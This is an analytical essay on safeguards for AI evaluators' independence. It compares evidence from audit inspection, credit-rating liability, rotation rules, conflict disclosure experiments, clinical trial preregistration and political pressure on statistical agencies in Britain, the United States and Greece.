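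Outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors or the firms have changed, because a firm sees its draft report and has 30 days to contest the findings, and the law keeps any resulting changes secret. A public body that inspected AI evaluators could avoid this problem by publishing its draft findings alongside the final ones. It could also have a second team reinspect a few files each year to check whether the inspectors or the evaluators had changed. Almost all the favourable research on inspection covers years when the inspectors were strict, so it provides little evidence about inspection by a board that has lost interest.

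### Liability

Congress also tried to make credit ratings more accurate through the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies over bad ratings and for the SEC to penalise them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate or informative. Instead, agencies issued lower ratings, and their downgrades gave investors less information.

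The trouble is that the penalties run in one direction. Investors sue an agency that gave a good grade to a company that collapsed, but nobody sues over a poor grade for a company that survived. An AI evaluator could end up in the same position. Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would cost the evaluator $20 million in damages, while wrongly raising an alarm would cost $1 million in lost business. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, raising the alarm is cheaper when

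q × 20 > (1 − q) × 1,

which is true whenever q is above about 5%. If damages rise to $100 million, the evaluator should raise the alarm at anything above about 1%. It has become much harsher without running a single extra test.

Warnings then carry less information. If two in every 100 models are dangerous and evaluators flag ten, including both of those, a flagged model has a one in five chance of being dangerous. If evaluators flag 40 to be safe, the chance falls to one in 20, and developers and governments have good reason to start ignoring the flags. But higher damages might also persuade evaluators to test more thoroughly, which would improve their warnings. Which effect is larger depends on how much thorough testing costs and how much it reveals.

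Dimitrov and colleagues tested which effect was stronger for ratings, using 26,625 rating announcements between January 2006 and May 2012. After the act, the odds that a bond got a speculative (junk) rating were 1.19 times as high as before for companies with similar finances. The odds of a "false warning", a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. A downgrade typically cut a bond's price by 1.02% before the act and by 0.65% afterwards. Bond investors reacted to upgrades as much as before, which suggests they had learned to discount bad news from the agencies in particular.

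The false-warning figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Few junk bonds default within a year, so the number of false warnings is close to the number of junk ratings. The unadjusted share of false warnings fell from 45% to 39% as the economy recovered, and the rise appears only after adjusting for companies' finances and market conditions. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so there were no missed defaults of that kind for stricter ratings to prevent. The study could therefore detect the drawbacks of caution but hardly any benefit.

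The act also applied to all the agencies at once, after a financial crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore approximated a comparison group by dividing industries by Fitch's market share. Where Fitch's share was low, Moody's and S&P had more future profits to protect, and the odds of a false warning were about eight times as high after the act. Elsewhere they were 1.35 times as high. A general recovery from the crisis doesn't easily explain that difference. I would still not extend the result to mortgage securities, which the study leaves out and where ratings inflation had been worst.

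Harsher ratings harmed the companies that received them. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the act, compared with similar companies that had no rating.

Liability can also drive evaluators out of the market. Another part of Dodd-Frank made agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in the documents that companies file when they sell securities. The agencies refused to let companies quote their ratings. The market for securities backed by loans froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, so a few refusals would have the same effect on AI evaluation.

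The FRONTIER Act has a similar one-sided penalty, since a verifier could lose its licence for approving a model with inadequate safeguards but not for rejecting a sound one. Penalising careless work regardless of the verdict would give evaluators less reason to reject models when in doubt. A regulator would then need inspectors who can recognise careless work.

### Rotation

Replacing an evaluator brings in someone who has no friendship to protect or earlier verdict to defend, but it also loses what the old evaluator had learned. Which effect matters more seems to depend on whether one person or the whole firm is replaced.

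China requires the partners who sign a listed company's audit to step aside after a fixed time, but the firm may stay. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, uses records that outsiders rarely see of the corrections Chinese auditors made to companies' draft accounts before publication. It finds that corrections were more common in the departing partner's last year and the successor's first, and concludes that audits were better in those years.

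The improvement in the old partner's last year probably came about because a colleague was about to read the files, which raises p, the chance of exposure. A new partner's perspective can't explain it, because the old partner was still in charge. ACCA (2018), an accountants' association, reported that auditors changed the accounts in three-quarters of cases immediately before or after a rotation. Measuring the benefit of rotation would also require knowing how often they made changes in other years.

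An audit partner who is close to their predecessor may be less inclined to expose the predecessor's mistakes. CUHK Business School reports that close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors raise doubts about how well China's rotation rule works. An AI evaluation group that rotates its lead evaluators could reduce this risk by having someone outside the team choose each successor.

Italy has long gone further and made listed companies change their whole audit firm after nine years. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and two colleagues found that new firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year while charging about 16% less, and more than recovered the discount later. The quality of clients' reported earnings was lower in a new firm's first three years than in later ones, evidently because the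 auditors were still learning the business despite the extra hours.

A second Italian study, which Cameran published with Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta in 2016, is more favorable to rotation. Italian auditors served three-year terms and could be reappointed twice. They became more conservative in their third term, when they could no longer be reappointed. That fits the condition for shading, because B had fallen. But audit firms also know a client better by their third term, which could explain part of the change.

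The Chinese arrangement looks better suited to AI, since a successor in the same group inherits the files, software and contacts. But the interval would have to be much shorter than in accounting. METR published summaries of its tests of three Anthropic models within about three months, so a lead evaluator on a five-year term could judge dozens of models from one developer before being replaced. It would make more sense to rotate evaluators after a set number of models than after a set number of years.

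### Side business

The evidence that consulting fees corrupt auditors is much less clear than many people concluded after Enron, whose auditor earned more from other services than from the audit. In 2001, American companies began disclosing what they paid their auditors for other work, which let researchers test the idea across many companies.

In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam tested whether consulting fees made auditors less willing to give going-concern warnings. They found no significant relationship between the fees and the warnings among more than 1,100 companies in financial distress. They thought that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the value of the fees.

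Other studies found signs of trouble in less visible decisions. In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported that companies paying their auditors relatively more for other services made larger unexplained adjustments to their profits and more often only just met analysts' forecasts. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew replied a year later that the result on adjustments depended on how researchers controlled for company performance. In Britain, Ilias Basioudis and colleagues found in 2008 that distressed companies with high non-audit fees were less likely to receive a going-concern warning, though an earlier American study of these warnings had found no clear link.

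The risk from side business may depend on the kind of service. In a 2004 paper subtitled *Was the U.S. Government Right?*, William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied companies that had to correct their accounts. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax advice had to make corrections less often, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work. Companies that paid more for miscellaneous services had to make corrections more often. A ban on all side services would remove the risk from miscellaneous services, but also any benefit from tax work.

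All these comparisons are weakened because companies choose how much consulting to buy. A growing company may buy a lot of it and also have accounts that are hard to audit. Sarbanes-Oxley later banned most of these services, so researchers can no longer observe many American auditors with large consulting contracts from their audit clients.

Credit ratings in India offer a cleaner test because agencies there disclose what issuers pay them for services other than ratings, and several agencies may rate the same issuer. Using these disclosures, Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker found in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (2018) that an agency that sold other services to an issuer rated it higher than agencies that did not. Issuers that bought such services also defaulted more often than their ratings implied, and both effects grew with the amount paid.

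An issuer might hire the agency that already thinks well of it, in which case the payments would follow the good rating instead of causing it. But if the agency's good opinion were well founded, the issuers it rated well should not default more often. Whether the agency was bribed or just too optimistic, investors who relied on its rating were misled.

AI evaluation is probably more like credit rating than like issuing a going-concern warning. If an auditor fails to warn about a failing company, the company may go bankrupt and the auditor may be sued within a year, whereas an evaluator's underestimate of a model's risks may never be discovered. The Indian evidence is therefore a good reason to bar firms from evaluating developers whose products they sell, as Accenture would be doing if it evaluated Anthropic. The case for banning minor technical work is much weaker.

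### Job moves

A job offer benefits one person, so it can affect an evaluator's verdict even if their organisation has nothing to gain. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. It compared each analyst's rating of the future employer with another agency's rating of the same company, before and after the move became a prospect. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving, but not the ratings of other companies they covered, so general leniency was not the cause.

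Elisabeth Kempf reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Job Rating Game* (2020). She linked Moody's analysts to the structured securities they rated and to their later careers. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate relative to their peers when their chances of a bank job improved. A talented person may work harder at a rating agency if good work leads to a better-paid job elsewhere.

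Both findings can be true. An analyst who hopes that some bank will eventually hire her gains from a reputation for accuracy, but once she is negotiating with a particular company, she can gain more by pleasing that company. Cooling-off rules don't distinguish between these situations, and a long cooling-off period could discourage able people from becoming evaluators.

A narrower rule would require evaluators to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin and bar them from judging that developer's models. At METR, disclosure alone did not stop an evaluator in talks with Anthropic from taking part in assessing the company. Under Dodd-Frank, if an analyst joins a company after helping to rate it within the previous year, the rating agency must review the rating. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule, and rerunning an evaluation would be fairly cheap if they had kept the tests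 and still had access to the model.

### How strong the evidence is

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Direction | Size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | DeFond and Lennox; Lamoreaux | Better audits | Adverse opinions up from 2.0% to 5.2% after harsh reports | Fairly high, if inspectors are strict |
| Liability | Dimitrov and colleagues | Harsher, probably no more accurate | Odds of a false warning 1.84 times as high | Low to moderate |
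| Rotating the lead person | Lennox and colleagues | More corrections around the change | Uncertain | Moderate |
| Rotating the whole firm | The two Italian studies | Worse early on, stricter at the end | 17% more hours in the first year | Low |
| Ban on auditors' side business | DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam | Mixed | No clear effect on American warnings | Low |
| Ban on raters' side business | Baghai and Becker | Less inflation | Larger where issuers pay more | Moderate |
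| Limits on job moves | Cornaggia and colleagues; Kempf | Less favour to future employers, perhaps less effort | Uncertain | Moderate for recusal, low for long bans |

To learn whether liability makes evaluators more accurate or mostly more cautious, researchers need cases in which they know the right answer. They could train some models to have a hidden dangerous ability, mix them with harmless ones, and randomly assign evaluators to contracts with different penalties. Suppose that evaluators with no penalty flag 14 of 20 dangerous models and 4 of 20 harmless ones. If evaluators who are penalized for missed dangers flag 18 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones, the penalty has mostly made them more cautious. If they flag 18 dangerous models and still only 4 harmless ones, it has made them more accurate.

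The same set of models could help measure the effects of rotation. Every successor would be new to the developer, but a lottery would decide which of them received the previous evaluator's files. If those with the files caught more of the hidden abilities, the difference would show how much evaluators miss when they lose their predecessor's knowledge. Comparing successors who had the files with evaluators who stayed on would then come closer to isolating the value of a fresh view.

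To study side business, researchers need better records more than they need an experiment. If evaluators had to publish what each developer pays them for other work, as Indian rating agencies do, researchers could compare different evaluators' verdicts on the same model. To study job moves, evaluators could record when job talks began, and a colleague could rerun the tests from the months before and after that date. A government that set up inspections of AI evaluators could also draw the order of the first visits by lot. This would give researchers a staggered start like the one the PCAOB produced by accident, but without the differences between American and foreign firms.

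## Does disclosing a conflict reduce the bias?

Disclosure is the most common safeguard in AI evaluation and a central part of AEF-1, probably because it doesn't need a regulator to enforce it, unlike most of the safeguards tried in accounting and credit rating. It could reduce bias in two ways. Readers could discount a report by someone with a tie to the developer, or evaluators could behave better because readers will know about the tie. Experiments with real money have tested both, and whether disclosure reduces bias depends on whether the people with the conflict could have avoided it.

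### Advice about a jar of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, and Cain's dissertation gives the full results. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. The students did this for six jars, which held $18.16 on average.

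Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and less the further off the guess was. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted the estimator to be right. Two other groups earned more the further the guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of those two groups, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the advice explaining how the adviser was paid.

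| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00 but widened the gap between advice and guess by only about $2.50, an increase that could be due to chance. Estimators' errors grew by 30%. Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more, though the experiment can't distinguish between them. Advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate, or they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

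The jar experiment was also flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people guessing the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, gave them better information. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly. The evidence that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that readers ignore disclosures.

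Even suspicious readers find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain and Moore asked 112 students about quantities such as the population of the United States after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Warning the students that the figure came from someone trying to mislead them made no significant difference to their answers. Expertise may not help much either. According to a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, *Study* (Maderer, 2019), conflict-of-interest disclosures had no effect on how scientific reviewers judged papers submitted to a journal. Someone who learns that an AI evaluator was discussing a job with the developer likewise cannot tell how far to adjust the result.

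### Conflicts people can refuse

The advisers in these experiments could not choose how they were paid. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers have that choice. Its advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of the grid and earned $5 for a guess within ten dots of the right number.

In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the guess was too high. Disclosure again increased the bias, raising the average advice from 29 dots too high to 92 dots too high.

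In the second, advisers could choose between $5 for an accurate guess and $10 for a guess at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they knew they would have to disclose their choice, 33% did. The share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

The third experiment, with 248 advisers, shows why these results are compatible. If advisers without a conflict are accurate on average, then

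average bias = share of advisers with a conflict × average bias of those advisers.

Without disclosure, 39% of the advisers accepted the conflict of interest and gave advice that was about 144 dots too high, so the average bias across all advisers was roughly 56 dots. With compulsory disclosure, 16% accepted it and gave advice that was about 146 dots too high, for an average of 23 dots. Disclosure lowered the average because fewer advisers accepted the conflict; those who did were no more honest. When nobody can refuse the conflict, disclosure can change only how biased their advice is, and it may increase that bias.

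An AI evaluator can usually refuse to own shares in a developer, consult for it or discuss a job with it during an evaluation, and having to disclose these ties could discourage evaluators from forming them. But evaluators can't undo a past job, and they can't test a model without access to it. Disclosure can't discourage unavoidable ties like these. It still informs readers, but the coin-jar experiment suggests it might also make some evaluators feel freer to be lenient.

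Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce advisers' bias if they saw the prevailing norm as putting clients first, or increase it if they saw the norm as putting themselves first. A clients-first norm is risky when a developer pays the evaluator, because the developer is the client but the public needs the protection.

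In Sah and Loewenstein's third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, with 24% of advisers accepting the conflict. But people in the experiment were told when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. A reader of an AI evaluation may not notice a missing statement, so a compulsory yes-or-no question is safer. The question has to be broad because, as Cain warns, people may rearrange their affairs to escape a disclosure rule. For example, an evaluator and a developer could agree to postpone job talks until the week after the report.

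### Bias that people don't notice

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In real life, a biased adviser may sincerely believe the advice they give.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this first on 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors judged five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. The half who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the half who imagined that an outside investor had hired them. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction and the title of their consent form included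 the words "Auditor independence and bias".

That experiment doesn't show whether the auditors believed their own verdicts. To find out, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with paid volunteers who were not auditors. In the first, buyers and sellers negotiated over a company, each with an agent who advised them on its value. The agents then gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

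Agents paid a flat fee were also biased, and tying pay to the sale price made no significant difference. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the last experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

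The bonus was only $3, and these agents had openly taken a side, which an AI evaluator is not supposed to do. Their closest parallel is someone who helps a developer prepare its safety case and then judges it. Still, the results weaken the case for any safeguard that assumes people know when they are biased, including heavier penalties and a general duty to disclose conflicts.

Other safeguards don't depend on evaluators recognising their own bias. One team could run the tests and pass the transcripts, without the developer's name, to graders who have never worked with that developer. Some graders would recognise the model from its style, but they would at least have no client to please. Evaluators can also decide how to interpret the results before seeing them, as medical researchers increasingly do.

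### What medicine learned from trial registration

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined evidence from 75 papers that compared these trials with others. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Standard checks of their methods did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which keeps participants from knowing who is getting the treatment. This is worrying for AI evaluators because it means a sponsored test can look as rigorous as any other and still favour the sponsor.

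*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives, to account for the possibility that companies choose to test better drugs. The antidepressant Effexor appeared more effective than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded only by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

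Most of the difference arose because a trial was more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. The published trials could therefore mislead doctors as a group even if each one was reported honestly. Developers who tested many variants on Arena and published the best score benefited from the same kind of selection.

Registration is meant to stop this. Researchers enter a trial in a public registry and name its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by an American public agency. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication,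 while all of the later ones had.

Choosing the main outcome after seeing the results may help explain why more of the earlier trials succeeded. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If researchers could have chosen that measure as the main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials could have reported success, which is not far below the earlier rate.

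Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. The later trials compared treatments with placebos about as often as the earlier ones, and 23 of the 25 had some industry support, which should have produced more positive results. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The public funder had also become more involved in running trials. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall.

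The timing also raises doubt, because 13 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding by 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. Their researchers therefore probably registered them after work had begun. Registration could still have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes at the end.

Two other studies strengthen the case for registration. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect shrank after leading journals began requiring registration in 2005, although other rules and habits were changing too. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) found a suspicious jump in results at the 5% threshold for statistical significance in drug trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Gujarat's auditors produced a similar pattern, with many reported pollution readings just below the legal limit.

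Registration has an advantage over disclosure here because it limits a biased researcher's choices, whether or not she knows she is biased. A reader also doesn't have to guess how large the bias is.

### Registering an AI evaluation

AI evaluators make many choices that registration could settle in advance. For example, METR's three ways of counting cheating gave three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an evaluator could also choose between two computing budgets and two reasonable lists of tasks, she would have 12 possible results and could publish any of them without lying. If she named one combination before seeing the model, readers could use the other 11 to see how much the result depended on her choices.

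A useful plan would name the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing budget, how cheating and failed runs will be handled, and the score that would change the conclusion. The evaluator would then report every run, including abandoned ones. If the tasks have to stay secret, she could show the plan to a trusted checker and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

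Some reporting standards have started to cover whether evaluators committed to a plan or interpretation in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to say what evidence could have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the people who built an evaluation published a timestamped plan before building it.

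A few researchers have tried preregistration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the problem of researchers trying different models and settings until they get the result they want. After a pilot with 14 existing models, the team registered its datasets, 11 configurations and exclusion rules on March 25, 2026. It then tested six models released after that date, so nobody could have adjusted the plan to suit those models' answers. Developers release new models so often that evaluators who test models regularly could easily do the same.

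Registration can also reveal problems that it doesn't prevent. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) registered four pass criteria for a model on October 1, 2026, and about 15 hours later filed an amendment that applied them to a different version. Li disclosed that the released version was the second to use the same test questions, and that the first version's results had influenced three design choices. This reuse makes the test less convincing than one with fresh questions, but the disclosure lets readers see why.

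The strictest rule comes from *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking whether AI research agents have really discovered something. Every confirmatory audit uses up part of a fixed error budget once it starts, even if it is never finished. If the budget allows a 5% total chance of a false pass, split equally among ten audits, each audit can have at most a 0.5% chance of one, so a developer gains nothing by repeating the test until it passes by chance.

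The main drawback of registering a test plan in advance is that evaluators often learn how to test a model by working with it. If they follow a rigid plan, they might miss a dangerous ability that shows up only after someone changes the prompts or tools. Evaluators should therefore be free to explore, as long as they report exploratory findings separately from planned ones and date any change to the plan. Registration also can't fix a threshold that was too lenient from the start. And an evaluator who knows a developer's previous model well may be able to guess which rules will suit the next one.

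### Testing disclosure on AI evaluators

None of the disclosure experiments used AI evaluators, who have reputations to protect and may face the same developer again. Reputation might make disclosure work better, but Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar experiment, found that reputation restrained self-serving advice only when conflicts were not disclosed.

Researchers could run a similar experiment with working evaluators. Each would grade the same ambiguous transcripts from a developer's model, after a lottery had sorted them into four groups:

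| | Tie not disclosed | Tie disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator must accept a paid tie to the developer | Grades show the bias from the tie | Grades show whether disclosure makes it worse |
| Evaluator may refuse the tie | Refusals show how many avoid it anyway | Refusals show whether disclosure deters more people |

The tie could be a small consulting contract that pays more if the model gets good grades. A panel that didn't know which developer had made the model would grade the same transcripts for comparison. With about 43 evaluators in each of the two groups that could refuse the contract, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 63% to 33%, as in Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment. Detecting a fall from 39% to 16% would require about 58 per group. That is feasible, though it would take a large share of the few hundred people who do this work.

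The AI Evaluator Forum could also test its own disclosure rules. If it added past jobs and pending offers to its checklist, it could randomly choose which of its twelve member organisations adopted the new questions first. All twelve would privately record their staff's ties from the start, and outsiders would regrade a sample of their evaluations. Twelve organisations are too few to detect a small effect. But if evaluators under the new questions kept the same ties and graded more leniently than the others, the Forum would have good reason to ban those ties instead of asking about them.

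## Can a public measurer resist the government that employs it?

Disclosure does little to protect a public institute from government pressure, because everyone already knows who employs it. Supporters of a public evaluator rely instead on legal independence like that of statistical offices. Disputes over official figures in Britain, the United States and Greece show how well that independence protects an office when a government dislikes a figure or wants to see it before the public does.

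### Ending ministers' early look at the figures

Until 2017, British ministers saw economic figures 24 hours before release and used the time to prepare their comments. The statistical code said the number of people with this access should be strictly limited, but it grew. In *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) used freedom-of-information requests to count the people who saw national income figures early. They found 10 or 11 a year from 2006 to 2009 and about 50 by 2015. The Department for Work and Pensions once shared employment figures with up to 300 people, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers' early access to official statistics comes to an end*.

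Some traders also seemed to know official statistics before their release. PublicTechnology's *Government under pressure to restrict pre-release access to statistics* describes an analysis of 207 British releases, 172 of which surprised forecasters. Prices had moved in the right direction beforehand in about 103 of those 172 cases (59.7%), compared with about 86 expected by chance.

John Pullinger, then the National Statistician, ended early access to his office's figures on July 1, 2017, and the Bank of England did the same later that month. The Office for National Statistics still allows exceptions but publishes the details of each one.

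Kurov and colleagues used the change to test whether information from early access had been reaching traders. A trader who knows a figure in advance can buy or sell before everyone else, which pushes the price in the direction the news will later move it. They tracked the pound's dollar price in the futures market from 2012 to 2019. Because prices already reflect what people expect, they measured each release by its surprise, the published figure minus the median forecast. They then calculated how far the pound moved with the surprise in the 90 minutes before publication and in the five minutes after it.

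Before the reform, a typical surprise in the retail sales figures moved the pound by about 0.22%, including about 0.10% before publication. Someone who had bought £10 million on good news would have gained about £10,000 by the time the figures were published. Consumer prices and industrial production showed the same pattern, and across the three figures an average of 42% of the movement came before publication. National income figures also moved the market, but not detectably before publication.

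After the reform, the early movement shrank by about 94%, leaving it too small to distinguish from zero. The reaction at publication grew by 32%.

The researchers compared the official figures with two private surveys of purchasing managers, which no minister saw early. Even before 2017, the pound hadn't moved ahead of the surveys, and its reaction to their publication weakened after the reform instead of growing. Its reaction to American economic news also weakened, by about 60%. A general change in the currency market therefore can't easily explain the change in how the pound moved around the official British figures, and the researchers found no significant effect from the Brexit referendum either.

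Leaks probably happen outside Britain too. *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2019) found that American stock and bond futures moved early before nine of 20 market-moving announcements, and that this early movement made up about 40% of the total move. The early movement was stronger where release procedures were less secure, but those announcements also differed in other ways, whereas Britain changed the rule for the same figures. According to Royal Holloway's *documenting information leakages*, Germany's statistics agency stopped giving journalists early access in December 2017, after The Wall Street Journal had applied the researchers' method to German data.

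The British evidence is circumstantial, since nobody traced a trade to an official. Some traders may forecast well or buy private data, such as satellite images, that helps predict the official figure, but neither advantage seems likely to have vanished in July 2017. The 94% is also imprecise, because the researchers had only about 30 releases of each figure after the change.

The study examined leaks, not accuracy. A minister who can't see a figure before publication has less chance to ask for a more favorable one, but nobody has measured whether the figures became more accurate. The total price movement around each release stayed about the same, so traders seem to have found the figures as informative as before.

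### The jobs report that cost a commissioner her post

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said, without offering evidence, that he believed the numbers were "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. The payroll company ADP had reported a month earlier that private employers cut jobs in June, which made the bureau's weaker figures more plausible.

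McEntarfer had very little protection. American law gives the commissioner a four-year term but lets the president end it early. The 2024 rule against interference covers the bureau's methods and publications but not its head. Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that the administration had also disbanded the advisory boards through which outside experts commented on the bureau's data.

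Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy, ran the bureau in the meantime. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had joined the bureau in 2015 and was on leave from it to work at the White House when Trump chose him. Hours before the vote, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

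Mutikani reported that there was no evidence of manipulation. Since the dismissal, the bureau has announced job losses in some months and a jump in inflation, which a captured agency would have wanted to hide. This is stronger evidence against crude falsification than against a small, steady distortion. The bureau's yearly check against employers' tax records, which cover nearly all jobs, could expose such a distortion. It would show the monthly figures overstating employment by more than they used to, although poorer survey data could have the same effect.

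The bureau's data have already become poorer. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after a year of layoffs and resignations. It has reduced the sample of prices used to calculate inflation and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. During a 43-day shutdown in 2025 it collected no household survey data, so there is no unemployment rate for October, the first gap in the agency's history. None of this is bias, and underfunding began under earlier presidents of both parties. But even if a government can't dictate a figure, its decisions about funding and staffing affect how well statisticians can measure it.

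Matsumoto told senators that he would be the bureau's only political appointee, and that career staff would approve any change of method and announce it in advance. That assurance depends on the staff keeping their job protections. The administration is moving an estimated 50,000 federal employees, mostly people who work on policy, into a category that unions say would make them easier to fire. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears the category will include statisticians.

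### The statistician Greece convicted

Andreas Georgiou came from the International Monetary Fund to run Greece's newly independent statistical office, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November he sent Eurostat revised accounts for 2006 to 2009, which it accepted. The revised 2009 deficit was 15.4% of national income, according to bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026).

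*The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025) describes how Greece's main parties on both right and left came to blame inflated statistics for the austerity that the country's creditors demanded. Xafa, a former IMF official, is firmly on Georgiou's side, but the dates and court rulings she reports mostly match those given by statisticians' associations.

The courts cleared Georgiou of inflating the deficit three times, the third in 2019. Prosecutors also brought a procedural charge, that he had sent the figures to Eurostat without asking ELSTAT's board to vote on them. Three judges unanimously acquitted him of this in December 2016, but an appeal court retried him and in 2017 gave him a suspended two-year sentence, which the Supreme Court upheld in June 2018. Yet the European statistics code gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility"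 for compiling and publishing its data, which is meant to stop a board from voting down a deficit figure.

Greek courts also convicted him of "simple slander", an offence that covers true statements if they damage someone's reputation. In May 2023, the Supreme Court annulled the ruling that had upheld this conviction, according to the American Statistical Association's magazine, Amstat News (2023). Two months earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had found that Greece denied him a fair trial on the procedural charge.

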